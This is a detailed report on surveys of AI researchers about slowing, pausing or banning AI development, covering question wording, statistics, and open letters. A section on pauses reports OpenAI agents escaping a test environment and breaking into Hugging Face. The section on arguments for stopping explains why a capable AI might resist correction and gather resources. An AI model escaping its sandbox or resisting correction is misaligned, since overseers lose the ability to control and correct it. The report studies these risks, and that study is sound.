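# What AI researchers say about pausing AI development and accepting the risk of losing control: the surveys and their wording

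## The main surveys and what they measure

People who publish on artificial intelligence (AI) have answered surveys about the future of their field since at least 2009. One series, begun in 2016, has had four rounds. The early surveys were mainly about when machines would match people. Later ones also cover how likely a catastrophe is, how fast development should move, whether it should stop, and what work researchers would refuse to do.

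The surveys' main results seem inconsistent. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, 51% of the researchers surveyed by the research group AI Impacts in December 2024 saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly lasting loss of human power. In a University College London survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. Most respondents to a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, opposed a halt to research on human-level AI.

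All three can be true. The 51% comes from a closed question, which offers fixed answers or a fixed scale. Respondents had to give a percentage for a disaster that the survey named. The 3% comes from an open question, which people answer in their own words, so they write down whatever worries them most. A researcher who gives extinction one chance in ten may well write "disinformation" because she thinks disinformation is nearly certain. AI Impacts' respondents fit this pattern. In that same December 2024 survey, 83% saw substantial or extreme cause for concern in AI-made falsehoods, while fewer than half saw it in a powerful AI with badly set goals. A person can also think a halt unwise at almost any level of risk, because a halt has drawbacks of its own. The three surveys also drew on different groups of people, which may explain some of the gap.

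### Five things a question can measure

Survey questions about how fast AI should develop measure preferred pace, so a respondent who chooses "slower" is asking for development to continue at a lower speed, not to stop. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), respondents chose the rate of global progress over the next five years that "would make you feel most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change of speed would affect all projects equally. This assumption removes the usual worry that rivals would not slow down, but it also means that the answers are little evidence of whether respondents want their own country or laboratory to slow down alone.

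Other questions measure support for a pause or a ban. A question about this might be, "Should companies stop training more powerful systems until someone can show that they are safe?" A pause temporarily stops a defined kind of AI development, for a set time or until a condition is met, while a ban has no planned end. It also matters whether the proposal would stop work on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, or work towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across most intellectual tasks. In a poll that the news outlet Cybernews ran in October 2026, 22.3% of respondents thought that AGI already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. A proposal to halt the work leading to AGI cannot mean the same to them as to a colleague who expects it in 25 years.

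A risk estimate is the probability that a respondent gives to a bad outcome. AI Impacts' standard question begins "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction" and also covers "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", meaning a loss of human power over the future. The literature calls either outcome an existential catastrophe. Another version of the question covers only catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or steer such systems, is one of several possible causes of catastrophe, since people could also cause one with AI that does exactly what they tell it to do.

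Some estimates are also conditional. In a separate question, AI Impacts asked respondents to suppose that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist at some point, and then to divide 100% among outcomes from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". HLMI is the group's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Someone who doubts that HLMI will ever arrive can consistently give a high figure for "extremely bad" here and a low figure on the standard question.

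Risk acceptance is the judgement that development should go on despite a given risk estimate. A survey could test it by asking, "If the chance of catastrophe were 5%, should the work continue?" Two researchers who both put the risk at 10% can disagree about whether to continue, because one expects cures and wealth and the other thinks no benefit is worth such a gamble. A risk estimate alone therefore doesn't show whether a researcher accepts the risk. Risk estimates also don't translate neatly into policy preferences, even within a single sample. More than four in ten of Cybernews's respondents gave an AI catastrophe this century a chance of at least 10%, as Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reported, while 15.7% chose a pause from a list that also included a slowdown.

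The last of the five, willingness to do a kind of work, concerns the respondent's own conduct: "Would you join a project with military uses?" The project is often dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Such research may have both civil and military uses, or it may advance both safety and capability, because the same experiment can contribute to alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend) and capabilities research (work on making them more powerful). The work researchers are willing to do can easily differ from the policies they support. A researcher may decline weapons work and still oppose a law against it, and another may want the whole field to slow down but keep working on larger models because she thinks her resignation would change nothing.

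### Who ran the surveys, and how

AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley, California, ran its surveys in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It contacts people who have recently published at leading AI venues. The first two surveys drew on NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the 2022 survey reused almost all the 2016 questions unchanged, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 the group added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, so any change after 2022 could reflect new people instead of new opinions. Grace and colleagues checked this by separately examining the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, and found their views very similar to those of the full sample.

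The 2023 survey has the best-documented procedure. The team collected about 21,800 names from papers published the previous year and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. It first ran a small trial, offering $50 to 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team offered $50 to everyone. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which the team hoped would avoid drawing mainly people with strong opinions about extinction, but it also linked to earlier rounds of the survey. Respondents took a median of about 16 minutes. Two philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the research.

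No respondent saw the whole questionnaire. To keep it short, the team gave many questions only to random subsets of respondents. It also often gave different subsets different wordings of the same question to detect framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a question is worded.

The 2024 round went out that December to authors of 2023 papers at the same six venues. AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio, 2,052 people replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis after the team removed those it had invited by mistake.

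Other groups have asked similar researchers different questions. Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed NeurIPS and ICML authors in 2019, but they changed many of the AI Impacts questions, so their results are not directly comparable with that series. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Respondents needed at least two publications in computational linguistics between 2019 and 2022, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Megosztja a kutatókat a mesterséges intelligencia emberiségre gyakorolt hatása* (2022).

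The AAAI survey accompanied the work of a panel on the future of AI research. Francesca Rossi, the society's president, led the panel, in which 24 experienced researchers covered 17 topics between summer 2024 and spring 2025. The survey's 475 participants came mostly from academia (67%) and from North America (53%), according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. Severin Field's 2025 survey covered 111 AI experts. AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed alignment researchers, a much narrower group than conference authors. Alignment researchers chose their work because of the risk of losing control of AI.

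Cybernews's poll is the newest and one of the smallest, with 103 respondents. They had all published or contributed to papers on AI or machine learning. Preprints counted, so the requirement was less strict than having a paper accepted at a leading conference. Of the respondents, 43.7% came from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America.

In the table, a dash stands for a missing figure.

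| Survey | Fieldwork | Population and recruitment | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts 2016 | 2016 | Recent NeurIPS and ICML authors | – | – |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | Authors of 2018 NeurIPS or ICML papers; 2,652 invitations | 524 | 20% |
| AI Impacts 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | Random half of the authors of 2021 NeurIPS or ICML papers; email | 738 | 17% |
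| Michael and colleagues | 2022 | Language-technology researchers with two or more recent papers; target population 6,323 | 327 | 5% of the target population |
| AI Impacts 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023, including advance notices | Authors of 2022 papers at six venues; email, with a $50 reward | 2,778 | 15% |
| AI Impacts 2024 | December 2024 | Authors of 2023 papers at the same six venues; email to 19,874 addresses | 2,052, of whom 1,580 in the analysis | 10% |
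| AAAI presidential panel | 2024–25 | Mostly academics, just over half in North America | 475 | – |
| Field | Published 2025 | AI experts | 111 | – |
| University College London | – | AI researchers | Over 4,000 | – |
| Cybernews | 1 to 9 October 2026 | Authors of AI papers or preprints; online | 103 | – |

### How to read the figures

On an agreement scale, people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement, and reports usually combine the levels of agreement into a single percentage who agree. In the survey by Michael and colleagues, 36% agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. That figure is the share of respondents who found such a catastrophe plausible, not the probability of one. Nor does it mean that 36% expect one, since a person who puts the chance at 2% may reasonably call it plausible. Scales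 of concern are also ambiguous, because a respondent who marks a scenario as an "extreme" concern may think it especially likely, especially terrible, or both, and the answers do not show which, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge in their results.

When a survey asks for probabilities, the mean answer can be three times the median. The median is the middle answer when all the answers are put in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. If five people say 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%, the median is 5% and the mean is 16%, and one person accounts for nearly all the difference. Real survey results can look very similar. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a study of an audience at Harvard University, used AI Impacts' standard extinction question and gives both averages for the 1,321 researchers who had answered it in 2023: a median of 5% and a mean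 of 16.2%. The median describes the typical respondent better, but the mean also reflects how worried the most worried minority are. If every one of them moved from 60% to 99%, the median would not change.

Medians can also mislead, because people tend to answer in round numbers. In 2023, the median answer to this question was 5%, and 47% of those who answered it gave 10% or more, so hardly anyone can have given a figure in between. With answers distributed this way, the median doubles if three or four people in every hundred move from 5% to 10%. By December 2024 it had reached 10%. Opinion may have shifted only modestly, even though the median doubled in a little over a year. The share of respondents above a fixed threshold is a more stable measure of change.

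A response rate is the number of replies divided by the number of invitations, so it depends on which invitations are counted. AI Impacts' 15% for 2023 leaves out 1,607 emails that bounced or failed; including them gives 14%. The 5% for the language-technology survey is calculated more strictly, as a share of everyone in the target population. Low rates are common in this kind of research. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis by Hamilton (2003) of 199 surveys, with a median response rate of 26% and an expected rate of around 10% for invitation lists of more than 20,000. Accuracy depends on nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not, and the response rate alone cannot be used to determine its size. A survey with a 10% response rate is sound if the other 90% think like those who replied, while one with a 60% rate can still mislead if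 the other 40% stayed away for a shared reason.

Individual results also seldom come from the full sample. Because AI Impacts divides its questions among its respondents, only 149 of the 738 people in the 2022 survey answered the standard extinction question, compared with 1,321 of 2,778 in 2023. The question on how much priority society should give to safety research had 167 answers in 2016, 263 in 2022 and 1,329 in 2023. For the earlier rounds, chance alone could easily produce a difference of a few percentage points between two years.

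## Preferring faster or slower progress

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers which "rate of global AI progress over the next five years" would make them most optimistic, offering five answers from "much slower" to "much faster", with "current speed" in the middle. About 35% preferred slower progress, 27% the current speed and 38% faster progress. In the December 2024 round, 34% preferred slower progress and 34% preferred faster progress.

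### What respondents had to assume

Respondents had to "assume any change in speed affects all projects equally". This removes the worry about rivals, but it also rules out a change in the mix of research, which many researchers want. In 2023, 70% said society should give AI safety research a higher priority than it does now. The 2024 figure was 72%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). None of the five answers fits a researcher who wants safety work and medical imaging to speed up and the largest language models to slow down. She might choose "current speed" because her wishes roughly cancel out, or "somewhat slower" because language models worry her most.

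A common reason to want slower progress is to give safety researchers more time before very powerful systems arrive. But if "all projects" includes theirs, working at half speed for twice as long would get the same amount done. Legislators, schools and employers would still have more time to adapt. Respondents who took the sentence literally thus had less reason to choose "slower" than those who pictured only the big commercial laboratories slowing down.

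The question also leaves out the downsides of changing the speed of progress and how anyone would do it, so respondents could pick the speed they liked best without considering either. Elsewhere in the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade with only half as much of various inputs. They thought a smaller fall in the price of computing would have reduced progress the most. A deliberate slowdown might therefore have to restrict access to chips, which would mean inspections, lost business, and perhaps lost grants or jobs for some respondents. Faster progress would take money and electricity that other people also want.

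The question also covered only the next five years. The combined forecast in 2023 gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, so for most respondents the question was about the years leading up to human-level machines. A researcher who wants rapid progress until 2028 and great caution after that would answer "faster".

### The answers in 2023 and 2024

The table's 2024 figures come from Portfolio and refer to the survey published as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A dash means the figure is missing.

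| Preferred speed | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower, in total | 34.7% | 34% |
| – of which "much slower" | 4.8% | 9% |
| Current speed | 26.9% | 29% |
| Faster, in total | 38.4% | 34% |
| – of which "much faster" | 15.6% | – |

In 2023, 80% of respondents chose either the current speed or "somewhat" faster or slower. Three times as many chose "much faster" as "much slower".

By the end of 2024 the share choosing "much slower" had nearly doubled, rising by about 4 percentage points. This is probably more than sampling error. Two random samples from a population whose views have not changed will still differ slightly, by an amount that depends on how many respondents answered the pace question. If all 2,778 respondents in 2023 and all 1,580 in 2024 had answered it, chance would shift the "much slower" share by no more than about 1.5 points in 19 cases out of 20. If only a quarter of them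 had answered, the limit would be about 3 points.

The fall in the "faster" share, from 38.4% to 34%, is less certain. Chance could produce a difference of about 3 points with the full samples and about 6 with samples a quarter that size. Portfolio's percentages for 2024 also add up to only 97%, and rounding can't explain the whole gap. Perhaps a few respondents left the question blank. If so, the "faster" share among those who did answer was about 35%, and the fall was closer to 3 points than to 4. The "slower" share barely changed.

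The group that wanted slower progress did not grow between the two surveys, but the portion of that group choosing "much slower" rose from about one in seven in 2023 to about one in four in 2024. This does not quite fit a general move towards caution, which would have shifted some researchers from "current speed" to "somewhat slower" and raised the "slower" total.

These calculations treat the respondents as random samples of the field, which they are not. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts finds names. If company researchers are more likely than academics to prefer faster progress, having fewer of them in the sample would lower the "faster" share even if no one changed their mind.

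### One result, two headlines

In the 2023 sample, about 35% of researchers wanted slower progress, 27% liked the current speed and 38% wanted faster progress. A newspaper could accurately report that 65% of AI researchers do not want AI to slow down, that 62% do not want it to speed up, or that 73% want a different speed from the current one, depending on which two groups it combined.

This happens whenever neither side has a majority, because counting the people in the middle with either side leaves the other in the minority. In the 2024 figures, 63% did not choose "slower" and 63% did not choose "faster". The headlines would be wrong if they used a stronger verb, such as saying that researchers "reject" or "oppose" a slowdown. A researcher who chose "current speed" named the speed that would make her most optimistic, and she may think a somewhat slower pace is nearly as good.

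The current speed was also the least popular of the three directions in 2023, but it would probably have beaten either of the others in a two-way vote. Against slowing down, it would win by 65 to 35 if people who want faster progress voted for it, as they presumably would. Against speeding up, it would win by 62 to 38 with the support of those who want slower progress. The answer to what researchers want therefore depends on whether one looks for the largest group or for the option that most people could accept.

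Cybernews's October 2026 poll led to a similar pair of headlines. Respondents chose how fast development of the most powerful models should go, and one option was a temporary pause. Playtech reported that almost 40% called for a slowdown. Alliancy, apparently adding the 15.7% who wanted a pause, reported that more than half of researchers wanted to ease off. A quarter preferred the current pace.

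The gap between the combined figure of about 55% and the 34% of December 2024 may mean that researchers have become much keener on slowing down, but the two surveys are too different to show it. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, since the margin of error with 103 respondents is about 10 points either way. But Cybernews asked only about the most powerful models, while AI Impacts asked about AI progress as a whole, and many people could want to slow the first but not the second. Cybernews also recruited its respondents differently and gave them different answer options.

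### A moving baseline

The meaning of "current speed" changed between October 2023 and December 2024, and it has changed again since. Most researchers in the 2023 survey already felt their field was accelerating. Grace and colleagues asked them to compare the first and second halves of their time in their own area of AI, and 60% said progress was faster in the second half, while 17% said it was faster in the first.

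There is some evidence of a further rise since then, at least at one company. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to the AI developer Anthropic for 11 weeks. In a report of 5 November 2026, they concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). METR measured progress by scores on well-specified tests, which may not reflect progress in general, and Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but thought it hard to say by how much.

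The share of researchers who chose "slower" was nearly constant in 2023 and 2024, but this could hide a change in the speed they would tolerate, because the answers are relative to the current speed. If the field had doubled its speed since 2023, a researcher who still thought the 2023 pace ideal would have to switch from "current speed" to "slower" without having changed her opinion. Someone who gave the same answer each time would have accepted a faster field. To detect such a change, a survey would have to tie the answers to something fixed, such as the year by which respondents would like AI to reach a particular capability.

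### Pace, risk and policy

In their main results, Grace and colleagues report the pace answers only for respondents as a whole, not by risk estimate, but the totals imply that some researchers who saw at least a 10% risk of extinction did not want slower progress. In 2023, 47% of those who answered the standard extinction question gave a probability of at least 10%, while 35% of those who answered the pace question preferred slower progress. Even if everyone who wanted slower progress was in the higher-risk group, about 12 researchers in every 100, or a quarter of that group, would still have preferred the current speed or a faster one. The 2024 totals, 51% and 34%, raise this minimum to a third.

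These figures are approximate because AI Impacts may have put the two questions to different people. They also don't show how many respondents both want slower progress and worry about extinction. Nearly everyone who wants slower progress may be worried about extinction, or many of them may be thinking of jobs and disinformation. People who give a high risk estimate may also have high hopes. In 2023, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes from HLMI.

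Preferring slower progress also does not necessarily mean supporting a law or a halt to development. A researcher might welcome a slowdown that came from technical obstacles or companies' own caution, but distrust any government that tried to enforce one. Conversely, a researcher content with the current speed may favour compulsory safety tests because she expects them to have little effect on the overall pace.

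Press reports have nevertheless treated the question as a measure of support for a pause. The Decoder's *A survey of 2,778 researchers shows how fragmented the AI science community* presented the 2023 answers as showing that researchers were undecided on whether AI development needs a pause. None of the five answers was a pause, and it is not obvious which one a supporter of a pause would choose. Stopping all AI work for six months and then returning to the old speed would reduce five years of progress by only 10%, which sounds more like "somewhat slower" than "much slower". Someone who wanted AI research to end for good would have had to choose "much slower", the same answer as colleagues who only wanted to halve its speed.

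Vox's *Thousands of AI experts are torn about what they've created* drew the broader conclusion from the same survey that experts seemed to disagree even more about what to do than about whether there was a problem. This fits the answers on pace, but it describes the survey as a whole less well, because seven in ten respondents favoured one course of action, giving safety research a higher priority.

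## Supporting a pause, a halt or a ban

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. OpenAI then paused parts of its work on frontier models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). OpenAI improved its security during the pause, and no other company had to pause its work. A worldwide ban on building machines more intelligent than people would be very different, and a researcher could consistently support one and oppose the other.

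Proposals to stop AI development differ in what would stop, how long the stop would last, what would have to happen before work resumed, who would have to comply and who would enforce it. Changing any one of these can change whether a reasonable person supports the proposal. A professor who would accept a limit on the largest training runs may object to a halt on "AGI research" because her own grant funds some of it. She may accept a six-month pause but refuse one that lasts until someone proves that a system is safe, because she thinks such proof is impossible and the pause would amount to a ban. She may also support a rule only if it binds every country, not just her own.

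### Halting AGI research until it can be controlled

In its 2025 survey, AAAI asked whether research aimed at AGI should halt until there is a way to fully control such systems. Most respondents opposed a halt, and the figure usually quoted is about 70%. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) describes this majority as people who either did not support a halt or thought it unenforceable. Some of them may therefore like the idea of a halt but doubt that it could work.

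"Fully control" is also a demanding condition. If it means ruling out every accident, nobody fully controls an aircraft or a drug, yet regulators approve both. A researcher who would halt AGI research until independent tests showed a low risk might still answer no to this question. So might one who thinks people can only learn to control AGI by experimenting on systems close to it, because the halt would stop the experiments needed to meet its condition.

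On a question about priorities in the same survey, 77% preferred designing AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, and 23% preferred the direct pursuit of AGI. If the same people answered both questions, at least 47% of them rejected a halt but did not want the field to pursue AGI directly. These views are compatible, because a researcher can think her colleagues are pursuing the wrong goal and still not want anyone to forbid it.

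The 77% is weaker evidence of caution than it looks, though, because few people would favor an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. Someone who thinks AGI would be enormously beneficial and fairly safe could choose the first answer with AGI in mind.

About 76% of respondents also thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, so a halt may have seemed to them like a large intervention against a distant danger. Still, among those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 61% named regulation as a way to make AI safer, compared with 72% for technical research and 74% for education, according to AAAI (2025).

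Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the halt question probably had far fewer than 475 answers. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning, and 31% took those on robots and other AI with a physical body. If only 31% (about 147 people) had answered the halt question, the margin of error around 70% would be about 7 points, which would still leave a majority. A bigger uncertainty is who chose the AGI questions. They may have attracted both enthusiasts and people who were alarmed, who would shift the result in opposite directions.

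### When to build AGI, if ever

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked, "Which best describes your position on when we should build AGI?" He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents could choose from four answers: people should never build it, they should build it "eventually, but not soon", they should build it soon but without rushing, or developers should make AI more powerful and more general as fast as possible.

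Only the answer "never" supports a ban. "Eventually" is compatible with a pause, but also with the field moving slowly without any rule. The answer in favour of top speed doesn't mention AGI, so a respondent could choose it because she wants better medical software quickly, whatever she thinks of AGI.

Most of the AI safety researchers in the sample chose "eventually, but not soon". Industry professionals were more divided, and 36% of them preferred rapid development. Field found little agreement within or between the groups. However, the groups were very small. His percentages for respondents' occupations fit a total of 86 people, including 57 academics, 14 industry professionals and eight AI safety researchers. The 36% would then be five people, and if two of them had answered differently, it would have fallen to 21%.

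The survey is more informative about why people differ. Field also asked respondents to rate the statement "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement). The average was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it. If people can always turn AIs off, they can wait for trouble before stopping development, but otherwise they have to decide beforehand. The averages don't show which view comes first, since wanting AGI soon may also make people more likely to believe that AIs can always be turned off.

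Safety researchers had the least faith in it, averaging 1.29, compared with 2.93 among academics and 2.71 in industry. Some of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else on when to build AGI may therefore come from disagreement about a technical fact rather than different attitudes to risk.

### Slowing and pausing in one figure

AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers seems to show much more support for stopping. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that roughly two-thirds of about 125 respondents "seem to support pausing or slowing AI development". The researchers recruited nearly all of the respondents through a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people regularly discuss the dangers of advanced AI.

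Because of the "or", the two-thirds includes both people who want development to run at 90% of its present speed and people who want every large data centre to shut down tomorrow. The rest do not necessarily oppose both options, since respondents answered this part of the survey on five-point scales of agreement and could give a neutral answer.

Other answers in the survey suggest a motive for supporting a slowdown or pause. Respondents generally did not think alignment research was on track to solve alignment, but most did not expect AGI within five years either. People who hold both views have reason to want more time and to think they can still get it. It is more surprising that a third of the respondents did not clearly favour even a slowdown, given how worried the group was about its own field's progress.

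Cybernews's October 2026 poll listed slowing and suspending development as separate answers. Playtech reported that 39.2% of respondents wanted to slow the development of frontier AI, 15.7% wanted to suspend it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. The percentages fit 102 answers, one fewer than the number of participants, with 40 people for slowing, 16 for a suspension, 26 for the current pace and 20 who gave some other answer. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) combines the first two groups when it reports that "more than half" favoured slowing or stopping.

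Even with a random sample of this size, the true share supporting slowing or suspending could be between 45% and 65%, so "more than half" would be the best guess but not a safe conclusion. For a suspension alone, the range would be about 9% to 23%, well short of a majority. The sample was not random, so the real uncertainty is larger by an amount nobody can calculate.

Of the 56 people in Cybernews's sample who wanted one or the other, only 16 wanted a suspension. If AE Studio's two-thirds had split the same way, about 19% of its respondents would have wanted a pause. Support among alignment researchers is probably higher than that, but the example shows that the combined figure is a poor guide to how many want a pause.

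Cybernews's 15.7% may also understate support for a pause. Respondents could pick only one speed, so those who would accept a pause but preferred a slowdown counted only as supporters of a slowdown. AAAI asked about a halt on its own. If about 70% opposed it, up to 30% may have supported it, even though that halt had a much stricter condition than Cybernews's "temporary" one.

Support for stopping AI development is even harder to infer from a question about maximum speed. Tech Brew (2025) reported that four in ten researchers in the University College London survey disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. A researcher could disagree because she wants a ban, or because she thinks companies should test their products for another month. As with the AI Impacts question on pace, no answer to this question can be counted as support for a pause.

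### Banning one kind of AI

A ban can cover only some kinds of AI. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 582 researchers in May 2024 about AI that could perceive the world or feel pleasure and pain from its own point of view. Unusually, they asked the same people about several degrees of restriction, including government action. Each respondent rated a random seven of fourteen statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), so about 290 people rated each one.

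Two-thirds of researchers (66%) disagreed with governments banning such systems outright, while 59% disagreed and 17% agreed that developers should never choose to build them. The difference between 66% and 59% could be due to chance, so there is little evidence that researchers objected more to the government's role than to the ban itself.

Respondents were much more open to measures weaker than a ban. They split almost evenly on immediate regulation, with 41% in favour and 40% against, but 78% disagreed that governments should never regulate these systems, and 68% agreed that developers should start putting safeguards in place now. One would expect these answers from people who take a risk seriously but think a ban is too blunt. However, Dreksler and colleagues point out that the safeguards statement did not specify the risks or who might suffer from them, so a respondent could have been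 thinking of harm to people, to the AI or to both.

The results may not carry over to a halt on AGI. Someone could want to ban AI with feelings because it might suffer, but accept a superhuman AI that feels nothing. However, 46% of respondents thought AI with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than AI without it, while 25% disagreed. Nobody could reliably enforce a ban on such AI without being able to tell whether an AI had subjective experience, and the median respondent gave only a 60% chance that people would be able to tell.

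### What open letters add

Thousands of AI researchers have signed public letters calling for a pause, a ban or a slowdown. These letters are often more specific than survey questions, but a count of signatures does not measure opinion the way a survey does.

The best-known letter appeared in March 2023. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The institute called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. It did not call for an end to other AI research.

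Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology interviewed some early signatories of the open letter calling for a six-month pause and found that their reasons varied widely. Relatively few were mainly worried about human extinction, and many did not expect the pause to happen or to achieve much if it did. Some mainly wanted to draw attention to the race between the big companies. A signature is therefore not reliable evidence that someone expected a catastrophe, or even that they thought the proposed pause would work.

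In October 2025, the same institute published a short statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially every intellectual task. The prohibition would remain until there was broad scientific agreement that such AI could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support for building it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed it. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that two current employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had also signed, although their companies would probably be among the first affected by such rules.

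Less than a year later, in July 2026, over a thousand people at leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research and Meta AI's chief scientist, according to The Straits Times' *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn*. The increase from two employees to over a thousand may partly reflect a change of mind, but the second letter was also much milder, and Anthropic employees took little professional risk in signing a letter their chief executive had signed.

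The letter was milder because it did not call for an immediate slowdown. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. They thought the world might need "the option to buy time" and currently had no way to do so. An employee could sign while hoping that nobody would ever need that option. Press accounts were less careful, and Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* said that researchers had "begged the US government to slow down AI development".

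A signature shows that a person was willing to be publicly associated with a text, which is informative when the text goes against their employer's apparent interests. The total is also the minimum number of people at these companies who found the request acceptable, but it does not show what share of their colleagues agreed. *AI researchers urge international safeguards as industry pushes for mechanisms to slow* (Hsiao, 2026) reports more than 1,100 signatories. That would be about one in five if 5,500 employees had considered signing, or one in twenty if 22,000 had.

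Nobody counts the people who decline to sign a letter, and they may decline for many reasons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not sign "Pacing the Frontier", but on the day it appeared he said in an interview that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. A signature count leaves out views like his, and it can't show a fall in support. The reported number rose from over 1,000 on the first day to over 1,250 in Information Age's account, but signature counts nearly always rise as more people hear of a letter, whether or not anyone's opinion has changed.

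### What the questions leave out

The table compares the terms of the survey questions and the letters. A dash means that the published description gives no detail.

| Survey or letter | What would stop | For how long | Who must comply | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI | Research aimed at AGI | Until full control is possible | – | – |
| Field, first answer | Building AGI | For ever | "We" | – |
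| AE Studio | AI development, or some of its speed | – | – | – |
| Cybernews | Development of frontier AI | Temporarily | – | – |
| Dreksler and colleagues | AI with subjective experience | No planned end | Developers | Governments, in one version |
| Letter of March 2023 | Training of models above GPT-4 | At least six months | All AI laboratories | The laboratories, or else governments |
| Statement of October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Until scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | – | – |
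| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | – | Frontier developers | An international system still to be built |

The surveys describe what should stop in more detail than who would have to stop it, and even the description of what should stop can be vague. YouGov and Rethink Priorities, which polled the American public, asked about a pause on "certain kinds" of AI work. Most of the disagreement among policymakers, however, concerns the last two columns. Respondents to AAAI's question have to imagine for themselves whether China would comply and whether inspectors would visit data centres. Two people who agree about policy could answer differently because one pictured a treaty and the other a rule for American universities.

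A better question would fill in every column. For example, a survey could ask whether researchers would support a two-year halt to training runs above a stated size, binding the United States and China, with inspections by both. It could then ask again without China's commitment. The difference between the answers would show how much of the opposition to a pause comes from a fear of stopping alone.

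### The arguments for stopping

The case for stopping in advance depends on the idea that people might not get a second try. AAAI's chapter on ethics and safety gives the main steps of the argument. People find it hard to state exactly what they want, as King Midas discovered when everything he touched, including his food, turned to gold. A very capable AI with badly stated aims would therefore probably pursue something its makers did not intend. Whatever its aims, it would be more likely to achieve them if it stayed switched on and acquired more resources, so it would have a reason to resist correction.

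With most technologies, engineers learn from accidents and repair the fault. Supporters of a halt think that the first serious accident with advanced AI could leave people unable to repair anything. They conclude that methods for controlling such a system must exist before anyone builds it. In their view, delay has drawbacks, but the benefits of AI would still be available a few years later, whereas extinction would be permanent.

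Opponents can accept every step of the argument and still object to the timing, since nobody has built the machine in question. On this view, a halt today would stop useful work on medicine and translation to prevent a danger that may be decades away. It would also rely on guesses about how the dangerous system might work. The AAAI respondents who thought current methods would not lead to AGI had good reason to find this objection persuasive.

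Supporters reply that there may be very little time between a clear warning and a disaster. "Pacing the Frontier" noted that leading companies believe they are close to automating AI research, and warned of a real risk that progress would then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. If this happened, governments could not spend five years negotiating. Some of the people building these systems already doubt that present methods are good enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", as Axios reported. He was arguing against maximum speed, not for a halt.

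### The arguments against stopping

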